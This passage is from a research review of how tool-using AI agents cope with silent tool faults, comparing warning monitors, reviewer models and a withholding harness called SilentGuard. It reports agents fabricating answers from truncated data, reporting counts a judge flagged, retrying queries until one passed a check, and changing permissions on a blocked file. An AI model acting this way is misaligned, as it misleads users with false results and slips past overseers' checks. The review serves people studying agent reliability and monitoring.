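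### Whether the agent saw the evidence

When an agent relies on a planted error, we can fault it for ignoring the signs only if there were signs to see. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,191 runs with planted faults to find out when the agent met evidence against the error.

In one of the faults, a user asks an airline agent to change a reservation. The tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation back, but it doesn't have to. Let $T_E$ be the step at which evidence contradicting the tool's report appears in the agent's history, and $T_S$ the step at which the agent first uses the affected information, for instance by telling the user that the flight has changed. The agent can have disregarded the evidence at $T_S$ only if $T_E < T_S$.

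In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). Contrary evidence appeared before the agent first used the report in 17 of these runs, after first use in 27, and never in 57. The 72% failure rate therefore does not measure how often agents overlooked contrary evidence, because in most of the failed runs they had not looked for any.

How often they looked depended heavily on the model.

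| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna always saw the unchanged reservation in time, and relied on the false report only once. GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw it too late, after relying on the report. A late check still has some value, because in 26 of the 27 late cases the agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end of the run, but it does not undo anything the agent or the user did in the meantime.

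Small changes to the interface also affected how often agents checked the reservation. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read it back, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never in time. They relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76. A tool's designer can therefore make agents appear much more or less careful without changing the model.

Another fault they introduced gives clearer evidence of inattention. They moved the return date in a booking to before the outbound flight and left the outbound date unchanged. Both dates were in the same response, so the agent could always have noticed the contradiction in time. The five models relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models in any of these experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better, but this error was simple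 enough that one line of code comparing the two dates would have caught it.

The same distinction affects how to read the other studies. Zhu and colleagues put the evidence in the faulty response, so their low success rates reflect missed signs as well as failed recovery. In Zhang and colleagues' study, any agent could find the truth by repeating the call, so the results depend partly on whether agents did. Some of Kraishan's wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, contradicted what the agent already knew, while others may have fitted everything in its history.

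The stock-lookup fault is the last kind, because nothing in the agent's history contradicts the figure of 120. A test with this fault would measure whether the agent thinks to ask a second question, such as how many products are in stock outside Leeds.

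## Experiments with monitors that warn the agent

Agents often miss silent failures, so researchers have tried adding monitors that check for problems and warn the agent. Outcome Monitors, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah, applies learned checks to each tool result and attaches a warning when a check fails. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives advice after a visible error and also checks the agent's final answer. Both monitors leave the agent to decide how to respond. They helped agents complete more tasks but did little about wrong data that looked normal.

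### Learning checks from clean runs

Panthi and Abdelfattah recorded 400 workflows in which every tool worked. For each tool, a program then looked for properties that held in all of that tool's recorded results. For most kinds of property, it required a minimum number of examples.

| Learned check | Property in the clean runs | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | The field appears in every result | No set minimum |
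| Type | The field contains only certain types, such as whole numbers | No set minimum |
| Echoed argument | The field repeats an argument of the call | 2 calls |
| Positive value | The number is always above zero | 3 results |
| Category | A field with a name such as "status" has at most 8 different values | 4 results |
| Linear relation | One field is always the same linear function of another | 4 results with 3 different values |
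| Date order | The first date is never later than the second | 2 results |

The linear check looks for two fields, $f$ and $g$, that satisfy $g = \alpha f + \beta$ with the same constants every time. If a weather tool returned the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the program would find $\alpha = 1.8$ and $\beta = 32$. The check would then catch an update that put a Fahrenheit reading in the Celsius field.

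The program accepted 15,041 properties in under two seconds, without a language model. To keep the test fair, Panthi and Abdelfattah divided the workflows into five groups and tested each group with checks from the other four.

The small minimums can produce false rules. If 10% of a shop's products are free, there is a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) that three random prices will all be positive. The program would then learn that prices must be positive, and the next free product would trigger a warning. Even so, the checks flagged only 1.39% of good results in Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests and caught 79.6% of planted faults. The earlier calculation of how often an alarm is right used these two rates.

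Panthi and Abdelfattah also derived checks from recorded traffic of 427 public APIs. These checks flagged 0.80% of the responses held back for testing. They did not establish how many of the flagged responses were faults, but some clearly were. For example, one flight API returned an error message about an invalid airport identifier in a response marked as successful.

### What the warning contains

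When a result fails a check, the agent still receives the full result, with a warning attached. This is one warning from the experiments.

| Part of the warning | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | inconsistent |
| Tool | get_weatherapi_alert_card_native |
| Broken property | learned_type_mismatch |
| Field | celsius_now |
| Expected | integer |
| Observed | string |
| Recovery tools | get_weatherapi_alert_card_native, get_visualcrossing_forecast_chip_native |

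The weather tool had returned the temperature as text instead of a whole number. The agent could call the same tool again, switch to the second weather tool, do something else, or ignore the warning.

The list of recovery tools came from ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of simulated workflows, which records the tools that can replace each other. For real tools, a developer would have to write this list.

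### Effect on task completion

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the same tasks with and without warnings, and every run contained a silent fault. The main test used 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows and four DeepSeek and Qwen models.

| Test | Completed without warnings | Completed with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, four models | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 (6%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
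| Retail, impossible order status | 6 of 50 (12%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Retail, payments that don't match the items | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |

In the main test, warnings turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures, but the agents still failed 230 of the 320 runs. Their standard prompt already included a general warning about tool failures, so the monitor's warnings helped beyond that advice. After a warning, agents switched to a listed substitute 49% of the time, tried some other tool 34% of the time, and repeated the call 14% of the time.

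The retail tasks come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. The figures in the table are for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose overall completion rate rose from 41% to 55%. On the same tasks, the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 12 percentage points. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose retail faults that their checks could express, so this experiment tested whether a warning helps once a check has found a fault. It did not measure how well the checks find faults in general.

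Warnings helped most when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. In AppWorld, the monitor issued a warning in all 32 faulty runs, but 23 tasks succeeded both with and without the warning. Two others succeeded only with the warning, and two succeeded only without it.

### The list of alternative tools

Further experiments suggest that the list of alternative tools mattered more than the description of the fault. In one, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning that listed alternative tools to every tool result, whether or not the result was suspect. Across 114 pairs of runs on two models, agents completed 29 tasks without the warning and 43 with it. They completed 30 when the warning omitted the list.

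Naming the broken property in the warning made no detectable difference to how many tasks agents completed. They completed 40 of 114 tasks with a specific warning and 43 with a general one that listed the same tools. The timing of the warning did not seem to matter either. Agents completed 33 tasks when the warning came with the bad result and 32 when it came with a later, good one. These tests could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more, so smaller effects remain possible.

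The warnings may therefore have helped mainly by pointing agents to substitute tools they had overlooked. None of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions mentioned a substitute. A developer could add substitutes to the descriptions without a monitor, but Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test this.

This explanation fits less well with the result from a simpler monitor, whose checks were based only on the tools' published schemas. It raised completion from 13 to 21 of 80 tasks, compared with 25 for the learned checks, even though only 12% of its warnings listed more than one option, compared with 92% of theirs. The simpler monitor's gain was not quite statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The learned checks had a clearer advantage in needing fewer warnings, 111 instead of 166.

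### Warnings about good results

False warnings can change what an agent does. In 114 pairs of fault-free ToolMaze runs, agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it. The monitor issued 16 false warnings. Five tasks succeeded only without the monitor, and five others succeeded only with it.

Whether the monitor helps overall depends on how many tasks encounter a fault. If $\pi$ is that share, $g$ is the gain in completion on faulty tasks, and $h$ is the loss on fault-free tasks, then

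$$\text{net gain} = \pi g - (1-\pi)h$$

The best estimates are $g = 17.2$ percentage points and $h = 0$, so the monitor gives a net gain however rare faults are. At the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals, $g = 11.25$ and $h = 5.26$, and the monitor helps only if more than 32% of tasks encounter a fault. A tool that has worked for months causes faults in a far smaller share of tasks, so a developer should first measure how warnings affect normal runs.

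### Faults that learned checks miss

Because the same people designed the checks and some of the faults, Panthi and Abdelfattah added a test with eight faults written by someone who had not seen the checks and modelled on incidents in a production system. The monitor caught about 46% of these faults, compared with 79.6% in the earlier test. It caught 83% of the faults that changed structured values, such as figures shifted into the wrong fields, but only 22% of those that corrupted content within plausible text. It caught an error page presented as content in 3 of 10 runs and never caught truncated output.

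The warnings did not improve completion in this test, because agents completed about two thirds of the tasks despite the faults. However, a run can count as completed even if it used the bad value. Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the bad value in 122 runs without warnings. It reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 still counted as completed.

Dip and colleagues tested the monitor independently on their simulated catalogue, whose wrong counts look normal. Seven models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulty runs without the monitor and 72.2% with it. The learned checks raised warnings in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free runs, so a warning did not indicate a fault. A count of 120 from the stock-lookup tool would also pass, because it is a positive whole number in the usual field. If the clean runs contained only positive counts, the monitor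 would flag a correct count of zero.

Dip and colleagues also obtained a more favourable result on ToolMaze, where adding Outcome Monitors to a prompt with a checklist of possible errors raised completion under silent faults from 23.2% to 32.7%. They used different models from the original study, which makes the original gain more credible for that kind of task.

### Silent ingestion

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* distinguishes agents that admit failure from those that give a false answer, a difference that completion rates don't show. In its test environment, RetryRealistic, agents work with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The environment has 30 multi-step tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer, and nine kinds of fault. The researchers tested four models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

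A separate model compared each final answer with the known result. It classified an answer as correct, as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, or as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result. Of 2,100 runs with an assigned fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 17.3% in a fabricated one and 37.1% in an honest failure. The table shows six of the nine kinds of fault.

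| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data, usually a truncated result, caused the most fabrication in every model. In one case, a tool returned half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of truncation, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output contained nothing to degrade.

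The researchers call the cause silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and builds an answer on it. The results didn't fit another explanation they had considered, that agents invent answers after repeated retries fail. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated 7.0% of their answers, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

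The retry counts alone don't prove that accepting the data causes fabrication, because a clear error also gives an agent more reason to retry. For better evidence, the researchers ran a controlled comparison that varied what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. The difference between partial data and the unavailable message was small for the smaller Llama model (37% and 33%) and large for DeepSeek (25% and 0%).

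In RetryRealistic, an explicit error did not prevent fabrication, although *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using its main prompt, found no dishonest answers after a server error or timeout. RetryRealistic's tasks have several steps and other sources of data, which may give agents more material for a plausible wrong answer.

The type of fault accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model for only 3.8%. The choice of model still matters in practice, since DeepSeek fabricated in 5.5% of runs and the smaller Llama model in 25.9%.

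### Checking the final answer

The researchers first tried asking a language model whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then moved most of the checking into code:

1. If the task asks for a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
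2. For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tools' outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks the new version.
4. A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

A rejection comes with advice, and the agent can revise its answer once. The second check is lenient enough that an answer with one genuine value and one invented value can pass.

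The monitor also supervises the agent's work before the final answer. Once a tool has returned an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, reviews each step and can give advice up to five times. Its instructions recommend, for example, retrying a timeout once or twice but finding another source if access is denied.

The researchers compared the full monitor with two alternatives. One was a "code-only" version that omitted the fourth check, and the other was a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value.

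| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Code-only final check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication for every model. It also raised the share of correct answers for three of them, with the largest gains for the two Llama models, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. For Claude Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but the share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some correct answers were lost because the recalculation code misread certain tasks, such as those that required a converted total.

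It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the final checks, because the researchers did not test the step-by-step advice alone. That advice came from a stronger model with instructions on how to recover from each kind of fault. As with the list of alternative tools in Outcome Monitors, being told what to do next may have helped the agents more than being told that something was wrong.

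The monitor helped least with partial data, the fault that caused the most fabrication. In 224 of the 324 runs assigned this fault, the monitor never acted, because a truncated result doesn't produce the error that activates it. Even when active, the monitor may accept a wrong total, because the total matches the rows that the agent received. If an agent reported 120 products in Leeds, the monitor would accept that answer too, because 120 appears in the tool's output.

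The honesty instruction worked best when agents could see that something had gone wrong. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% after a permission error but didn't help with partial data. The status line in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* worked much better, but most of the tool responses it was tested on were visibly unusable.

In a separate test, the researchers let agents change the permissions on a file they could not read. DeepSeek's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model reached 4.2%. Changing the permissions counts as recovery in the benchmark, but in a real system someone may have blocked the file on purpose.

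### A second model as reviewer

A second language model might catch faults that fixed rules miss. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) tested a reviewer that reads each tool call before it runs and can send it back for revision up to five times. The reviewer raised average success on customer-service tasks from 48.7% to 55.8%. All the gain came from telecoms tasks, where success rose from 41% to 64%, while airline and retail results fell slightly. With the reviewer, the customer-service tasks took 2.4 times as long, and single tool calls in another benchmark took 6.2 times as long.

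A reviewer can also make correct calls wrong. The first version often rejected valid calls because they had no results yet. Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and broke 11.7% of its correct responses. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy figures. If an agent gets 91% of calls right, the reviewer would correct about 33 calls in every 1,000 and break about 106, which would lower accuracy, but the reported accuracy rose slightly. One or both rates probably refer to a different set of calls.

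A more basic limitation of this design is that no one reviews what the tool returns. A request for the stock in Leeds is correct, so the reviewer should approve it, and the wrong count of 120 then reaches the agent unchecked. The reviewer might notice the error in the conversation when it checks a later call, but it would have no new evidence about the true count.

Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their monitor with a version of this reviewer on 80 ToolMaze workflows and two models. Dip and colleagues compared the two methods on their catalogue.

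| Measure | No monitor | Outcome Monitors | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze tasks completed, out of 160 | 29 | 53 | 35 |
| Model cost for those tasks | $1.85 | $1.98 | $11.09 |
| Wrong answers from a faulty catalogue | 74.0% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Time per faulty catalogue run | 9.2 s | 8.8 s | 25.0 s |

The ToolMaze comparison may put the reviewer at a disadvantage, because only the warnings included a list of substitute tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah also used DeepSeek models as reviewers instead of the models Ta and colleagues chose. But the difference in cost is large, and the catalogue results suggest that a reviewer does no better than learned checks when a wrong value looks normal.

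When Dip and colleagues had a judge model review each count after the call and advise the agent, 71.7% of answers were still wrong. When the judge was also given the results of extra consistency queries, it flagged most of the faults, but agents usually reported the flagged count anyway.

Models are also poor at judging whole runs after the agent has finished. AUROC, a common measure, is the probability that a judge gives a random failed run a higher failure score than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested language models on runs in which agents might falsely claim success, and none scored above 0.65 on a customer-service benchmark. On AppWorld, a checklist raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.537, while a detector trained for the task reached 0.953. The judges tended to give higher failure scores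 to agents that admitted failing than to agents that wrongly claimed success.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) suggests a reason for such low scores. Its judge scored 0.433 on τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of a database that the judge could not inspect. A successful run and a failed one can end with the same polite message. The result comes from only one judge and one prompt, and a judge with access to the database might do much better.

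### Written reasoning and fabrication

The RetryRealistic researchers also had their agents choose each action without written reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed faults less often than ordinary models from the same families.

The RetryRealistic researchers compared the same agents with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared pairs of related models. The ordinary model in each pair could also write out its thoughts before acting, and the two models may have differed in training. The ordinary models' results therefore don't show what happens when an agent stops reasoning in writing.

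The studies also measured different outcomes. RetryRealistic measured whether the final answer was false, while Kraishan measured whether the agent's next message treated the tool's result as a problem. If an agent recognised a fault without mentioning it and later reported that the data was unavailable, Kraishan would count it as missing the fault, but RetryRealistic would count it as an honest failure.

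As in Kraishan's study, more reasoning did not help agents recover. Without written reasoning, the share of correct answers in RetryRealistic barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. When Panthi and Abdelfattah gave two DeepSeek models a budget of 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning, the models completed 27 of 160 faulty tasks without warnings, the same as with extended reasoning turned off. With warnings, they completed 55.

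## Experiments with withholding suspect results

Outcome Monitors and similar systems warn the agent about a suspect result and let it decide what to do. The harness can instead withhold the result, so the agent never reads it. This makes sense if bad evidence is worse than none, and *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found a case where it was. An agent scored 44.8 out of 100 on answer accuracy (F1) with clean search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with shuffled ones.

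The most detailed test of withholding used SilentGuard, a harness that Dip and colleagues built around the count identity and other exact checks. It sharply reduced wrong answers, but mostly by giving no answer.

### How SilentGuard works

SilentGuard handles each tool result in up to four steps:

1. The harness runs every check it has for the tool. If the result passes them all, the agent receives it unchanged.
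2. If a check fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result only if it passes.
3. If the new result fails an exact check, the harness removes the value and tells the agent not to guess it.
4. If the new result fails only learned checks, the agent receives it with a warning.

The choice between withholding and warning depends on how often a check is likely to flag a good result. For a learned check that held on all $n$ of its clean examples, the estimated false-alarm rate is

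$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is the rule of succession, a standard estimate of the chance that something will happen next time if it has not happened in $n$ trials. A check that prices are positive, learned from three examples, gets an estimate of 1/5, or 20%. Exact checks count as having infinitely many examples, so their estimate is zero. The harness withholds a result if the estimate is at most 1%, so a learned check needs at least 98 clean examples to qualify.

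No learned check in the experiments had that many. The best-supported one had 52, which gave an estimate of 1.85%, so SilentGuard withheld results only when they failed exact checks. Dip and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing earlier results, but any cutoff below 1.85% would have led to the same decisions. With a 5% cutoff, SilentGuard would have withheld results instead of issuing warnings in about a third of the 2,448 cases where it warned.

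When a tool rarely returns bad output, most flags can be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a developer with thousands of clean examples might want a much stricter cutoff.

The harness also controls the final answer, because an agent can look for a number elsewhere after the harness withholds the first one. It accepts only a count that passed the checks. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined. The query that produced the accepted count must have at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without this rule, an agent whose Leeds count was withheld could ask how many products are in stock anywhere, receive a correct 120, and report it as the Leeds figure.

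### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard with 36 questions, such as how many tumour samples passed quality control, about their catalogue of 400 records. Seven open-weight models answered each question twice with no fault and twice under each of six faults. Each fault lasted for the whole run, and the count identity can detect all six.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
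|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and permitted it to abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning barely reduced wrong answers, even though it used the same check as SilentGuard. Agents did notice the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after it, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found similar behaviour with web search, code execution and delegation to other models, where agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on without warning the user.

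When a short prompt allowed the agent to answer that the count could not be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without a check, this permission had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the agent had no reason to doubt the count. The results also varied widely by model. Other work suggests that models are generally inconsistent about when to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should complete and one it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

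Enforcement also requires evidence. Dip and colleagues tested their judge model with and without the results of the extra queries. The judge either advised the agent or had the harness block the count.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers when the judge advised | Wrong answers when the harness blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The request and response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The request, response and extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

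With the extra queries, the judge flagged a count in 82.4% of faulty runs. When its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. The judge also flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs, so letting code check the arithmetic makes more sense.

Removing the failed count from the agent's view also matters. In another version, the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed count visible. On average, 8.8% of answers were wrong, rising to 24.8% for the worst model. In about half of the wrong answers, the agent had tried different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

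### Results with GPT-5.6

Dip and colleagues later repeated the main comparison with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The table shows wrong answers under faults.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning with permission to abstain | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

On average, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Sol was the worst of the three models without a guard but responded well to warnings, so a model's behaviour without a guard does not predict whether a warning will be enough.

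These models could also run the check themselves. When the prompt told them to, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models refused most of those tasks. With SilentGuard, they answered 98.1% of fault-free tasks correctly.

The warning also lowered fault-free accuracy, to 71.8%. This is hard to explain, because the check should not fail on a correct count. Dip and colleagues ran these tests on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech. Outsiders cannot investigate because company policy bars the release of the logs. Dip and colleagues also added the tests after their planned experiments and made no predictions for them.

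### Results with live services

In a test on live services, agents answered five questions with each of nine public research databases, using documentation in which one filter name was wrong. Compared with no guard, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement came from a simpler check.

Checking parameter names against the published list did just as well on its own, with 21.0% wrong and 70.8% correct. The check stops a faulty request before it runs and gives the agent the allowed names. Agents could recover because the service still worked and only their request was wrong. In the catalogue tests, the tool itself was faulty, so rewording the request could not fix the problem.

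Most of the remaining errors involved four databases that expect filters inside a search string, so the agent cannot learn the right syntax from a list of parameter names. With accurate documentation, SilentGuard did no measurable harm. Agents answered 92.4% of questions correctly with it and 92.1% without it.

Another test gave the agents a valid parameter name but the wrong date format for iNaturalist, the wildlife database. The parameter check could not help, and with it as the only safeguard, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard's value-swap check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but 77.1% of runs ended without a count and only 2.9% were correct. Dip and colleagues had predicted that at least half would be correct, because agents given the right format answered correctly 88.6% of the time. Knowing that a filter had failed was evidently not enough for the agents to work out the right date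 format.

### Lost answers and missed faults

In the catalogue tests, SilentGuard also reduced correct answers under faults, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Agents could still answer correctly because the tool returned the right count in 19.4% of the faulty cases. Most of these cases involved the fault that drops the word "not". That fault makes the identity fail even when the reported count is right, so SilentGuard withheld those counts too.

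Dip and colleagues then wrote six new faults after fixing the design, and ran the harness on 216 counts without an agent.

| Harness | Wrong counts released | Correct counts released | Counts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 (61.1%) | 84 (38.9%) | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 (24.5%) | 41 (19.0%) | 122 (56.5%) |

Of the 122 withheld counts, 79 were wrong and 43 were right. All 53 wrong counts that were not withheld came from two faults. One matched word stems instead of whole words, and the other counted some records twice. Both faults can leave the count identity true. These results are a better guide than the 1.7% to how SilentGuard would handle an unfamiliar fault.

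The cost was higher when the answer was a list of records instead of a count. Under new kinds of fault, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let $c_0$ and $w_0$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers without a guard, and $c_1$ and $w_1$ the shares with one. If a wrong answer does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, withholding helps under faults when

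$$\lambda > \frac{c_0 - c_1}{w_0 - w_1}$$

For counts in the main test, the threshold is $(16.4 - 2.4)/(74.0 - 1.7) \approx 0.19$, so withholding helps even if a wrong count does little harm. For lists under new faults, the threshold is about 1.9, so withholding helps only if a wrong list does nearly twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

SilentGuard needs no extra model calls, but its checks take time. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds, compared with 9.2 without a guard. The full check sent an average of 5.2 extra queries. Stopping at the first failure would detect the same faults with 2.3 queries, but checking fault-free results would still take all 5.2.

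### Risk and coverage

A system that never answers has no wrong answers, so a fall in wrong answers means little without the number of tasks the system still answers. Coverage is the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}{\text{all tasks}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}$$

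Dip and colleagues combined their fault-free and faulty results to estimate coverage and risk at different fault rates. If a quarter of tasks encounter a fault, an unguarded agent has 90% coverage and 24.6% risk, while SilentGuard has 67% coverage and 3.3% risk. The table shows approximate outcomes for 1,000 tasks.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 678 | 221 | 101 |
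| Judge with extra queries, as advice | 692 | 218 | 90 |
| SilentGuard | 643 | 22 | 335 |

Based on the earlier figures, the share of correct answers is $0.75 \times 84.9 + 0.25 \times 16.4 \approx 67.8\%$ without a guard and $0.75 \times 84.9 + 0.25 \times 2.4 \approx 64.3\%$ with SilentGuard. SilentGuard removes about 200 wrong answers and loses about 35 correct ones.

Random abstention is a useful comparison because it lowers coverage but leaves risk unchanged on average. If the unguarded agent abstained at random until its coverage fell to 67%, it would still give about 165 wrong answers in 1,000 tasks, compared with SilentGuard's 22. However, Gurram tested a rule-based monitor that abstained on suspicious runs and found it did no better than random abstention at the same coverage.

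The calculation for SilentGuard assumes an unchanging catalogue, so its exact checks raise no false alarms on fault-free tasks. They could raise some with live data. A fault rate of 25% is also far too high to assume for a tool that has worked for months.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes a harness for research groups that, in one test, reduced risk from 51.8% to 10.4% while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. The share of all questions answered correctly rose from about 41% to 56%. Withholding alone can't increase the number of correct answers, so the harness must also have helped the model find them.

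### Sending every call twice

A much simpler method, blind retry, sends every call twice and uses the second response. On ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, blind retry completed more tasks than SilentGuard when the fault was brief. SilentGuard could use only learned checks on ToolMaze, so it warned the agent and never withheld a result. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Which calls were faulty | Checklist and Outcome Monitors | SilentGuard | Same checklist and monitors, with blind retry |
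|---|---|---|---|
| First call only | 39.9% | 47.6% | 60.4% |
| First two calls | 32.5% | 46.4% | 56.0% |
| Every call | 25.6% | 24.4% | 27.0% |

Blind retry can clear a fault without detecting it, while SilentGuard repeats a call only after a check fails. Dip and colleagues had expected SilentGuard to do better. Of the 39 predictions they recorded before their experiments, 13 failed, including four about blind retry on ToolMaze.

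Retrying did not help with persistent faults. It left 74.4% of catalogue answers and 89.5% of live-database answers wrong. It also repeated actions such as bookings, payments and messages, averaging 2.36 repeated actions per ToolMaze run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness could avoid repeating such actions by retrying only calls that read data.

Retrying is also risky after a timeout, because the action may have succeeded even though its response was lost. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated this in two workflows, one for new customers and one for invoices. At the highest fault level, agents instructed to retry immediately duplicated an action in 72% of customer runs and 76% of invoice runs. When the harness first checked whether the action had already happened, the rate fell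 to 20% in both workflows. Each condition had only 25 runs, but the difference is large.

### Automatic repair

The harness can try to correct a suspect count by running different queries instead of withholding it. Dip and colleagues tested a version that released a repaired count only if it passed its own check. On the six original faults, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. At a 25% fault rate, repair gave an estimated 80% coverage and 3.9% risk, which looks better than SilentGuard's 67% and 3.3%.

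This method was unreliable on the new faults. The check flagged 122 counts, and the harness repaired 87 of them. It marked all 87 as verified, but 49 were wrong. When one part of the database failed to respond, for example, repair gave the wrong count in 34 of 36 tasks. A repaired count can pass its check for the same reason that stale data can.

Training a model to repair counts caused a similar problem. Dip and colleagues trained one copy of the small model Phi-4-mini to refuse after a failed check and another to repair the count. On unfamiliar faults, the copy trained to refuse gave 6.7% wrong answers and the copy trained to repair gave 45.3%.

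### Why warnings worked better elsewhere

In Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, warnings helped agents complete more tasks, but in the catalogue tests they barely reduced wrong answers. These results are compatible because agents in ToolMaze could often switch to a substitute tool that the warning listed, while the fault in the catalogue tests affected every call, so agents rarely had a way to get the right count.

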